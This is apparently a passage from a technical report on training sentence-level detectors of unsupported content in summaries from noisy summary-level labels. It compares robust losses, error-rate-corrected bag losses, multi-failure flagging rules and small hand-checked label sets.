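One remedy is a loss that limits the influence of any single label. If a model scores a sentence at 0.05 and the label is 1, cross-entropy gives a gradient of 0.95 on the network's raw output. Squared error gives only 0.09, so labels that contradict a confident prediction have little effect on training. HaMI's linear loss behaves similarly. The drawback is that the model also learns slowly from its own confident mistakes, because they produce the same small gradients as wrong labels.

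Peng and Zhang use squared error in a loss that estimates the error on single instances without instance labels. With π for the share of all sentences that are supported, and L(p, y) for the loss of score p against label y, it is

R = average of L(p, 0) over all sentences + π × average of [L(p, 1) − L(p, 0)] over sentences in supported summaries.

The first part of the loss treats every sentence as unsupported. The second part corrects this for supported sentences, using the passed summaries as a sample of them. With cross-entropy, the correction has no lower limit, because a flexible model can keep reducing L(p, 1) − L(p, 0) by becoming more confident about those sentences. Peng and Zhang saw the total fall far below zero, which can't happen with squared error.

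Random false alarms do little harm to this estimate, since they only shrink the sample of passed summaries. Missed faults contaminate the sample, but in the 1,000 summaries above they make up 2.4% of its sentences. False alarms that mostly hit difficult sentences would bias the estimate, because the passed summaries would then contain too many easy ones. The full method also adds constraints based on the bag labels, which make it somewhat sensitive to false alarms again.

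Peng and Zhang tested the method on images and on text posts from 20 Newsgroups. They report results similar to training on instance labels. However, they assembled the bags at random, so the instances were independent, and the task was to recognise groups of topics. Nobody seems to have tried this loss on summaries.

### Building the error rates into the bag loss

If a developer knows roughly how often reviewers err, the bag loss can allow for it. Let f be the share of supported summaries that reviewers flag, and m the share of faulty summaries that they pass. When the model thinks a summary is fully supported with probability p_B, the chance that a reviewer passes it is

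(1 − f) p_B + m (1 − p_B).

Cross-entropy then compares this number, instead of p_B, with the reviewer's label. The effect is similar to giving each bag a soft label between 0 and 1.

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, a flag on the running example raises the third sentence's chance of being unsupported from 0.40 to 0.59, compared with 0.68 if flags were always right. The same rates would change PsLab, which should leave every label at 1 when the lowest-scoring sentence in a flagged summary scores above (1 − m)/(1 − m + f) = 0.82. Above that score, the combination of a fully supported summary and a mistaken reviewer is more likely than a fault in that sentence. Makhija and colleagues don't test either change.

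Soft labels could also come directly from several reviewers, so that a summary passed by three out of five would be labeled 0.6. This keeps information about doubtful cases, but taking the minimum over sentence scores would apply all of it to the lowest-scoring sentence.

### Requiring more than one failed sentence

When a checker produces bag labels from instance verdicts, the developer can change the rule that combines the verdicts. Delgado proposes flagging a bag only if at least c instances fail. For a bag of 100 instances with a 1% error rate per instance, raising c from 1 to 10 cuts the false-alarm rate from 63% to less than one in ten million.

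Delgado also reports that this rule misses only 0.24% of bags with five positive instances, which can't be right. Such a bag produces about six failures on average, so a rule requiring ten would miss it more than 99% of the time. The published formula leaves out cases with few false alarms among the other 95 instances. With c = 4, the rule would give about 2% false alarms on this example and miss almost no bags.

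The rule is less suitable for summaries, because many have only one unsupported sentence. For ten-sentence summaries with a 5% false-alarm rate per sentence, c = 2 reduces false alarms on supported summaries from 40% to 9%. But even if the checker catches 90% of unsupported sentences, the rule would flag only 34% of summaries with a single unsupported sentence, and usually because the checker also flagged a supported sentence by mistake. Delgado tested the rule on molecules and images of colon cancer, not on text.

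### Filtering and a small set of careful labels

Work on text has mainly used filtering to deal with label errors. HaMI's double judging takes little compute but uses the same model twice. VeriGray's check uses five models and sends disputed labels to people instead of deleting them, which keeps the hard cases. Ding and colleagues dropped a second round in which language models confirmed suspected errors, because that round led them to miss more real errors. For summary labels, a developer could also let reviewers mark content that needs outside knowledge, then either apply one rule to all of it or leave those summaries out.

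Much recent work on noise in MIL addresses a different problem, wrong instance labels in bags whose own labels are correct. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning*, repeatedly relabel the instances of flagged bags and retrain, with constraints that stop the model from classifying every instance as sound. They tested this on digits, standard MIL benchmarks and microscope slides. *Denoising Mutual Knowledge Distillation in Bi-Directional Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) trains a bag classifier and an instance classifier together on slides and tries to avoid fitting noisy training signals. Both methods make the standard MIL assumption that an unflagged bag contains only supported instances, so if a labeller missed a fault, every instance in that bag would still be treated as supported in training.

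A small set of sentence labels can improve training on text. FRACTAL showed this in an experiment with 20% of the sentence labels, though on WikiCatSum those labels gave a higher AUC-ROC when used without the bag-labelled data. A much smaller set is enough to measure the noise in the bag labels. If a developer rechecks 100 passed and 100 flagged summaries sentence by sentence and finds that 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, the standard error of each estimate is about four percentage points. The developer can then calculate f and m for the corrected loss from these two estimates and the overall share of flagged summaries, and can also use the rechecked sentences as a validation set.
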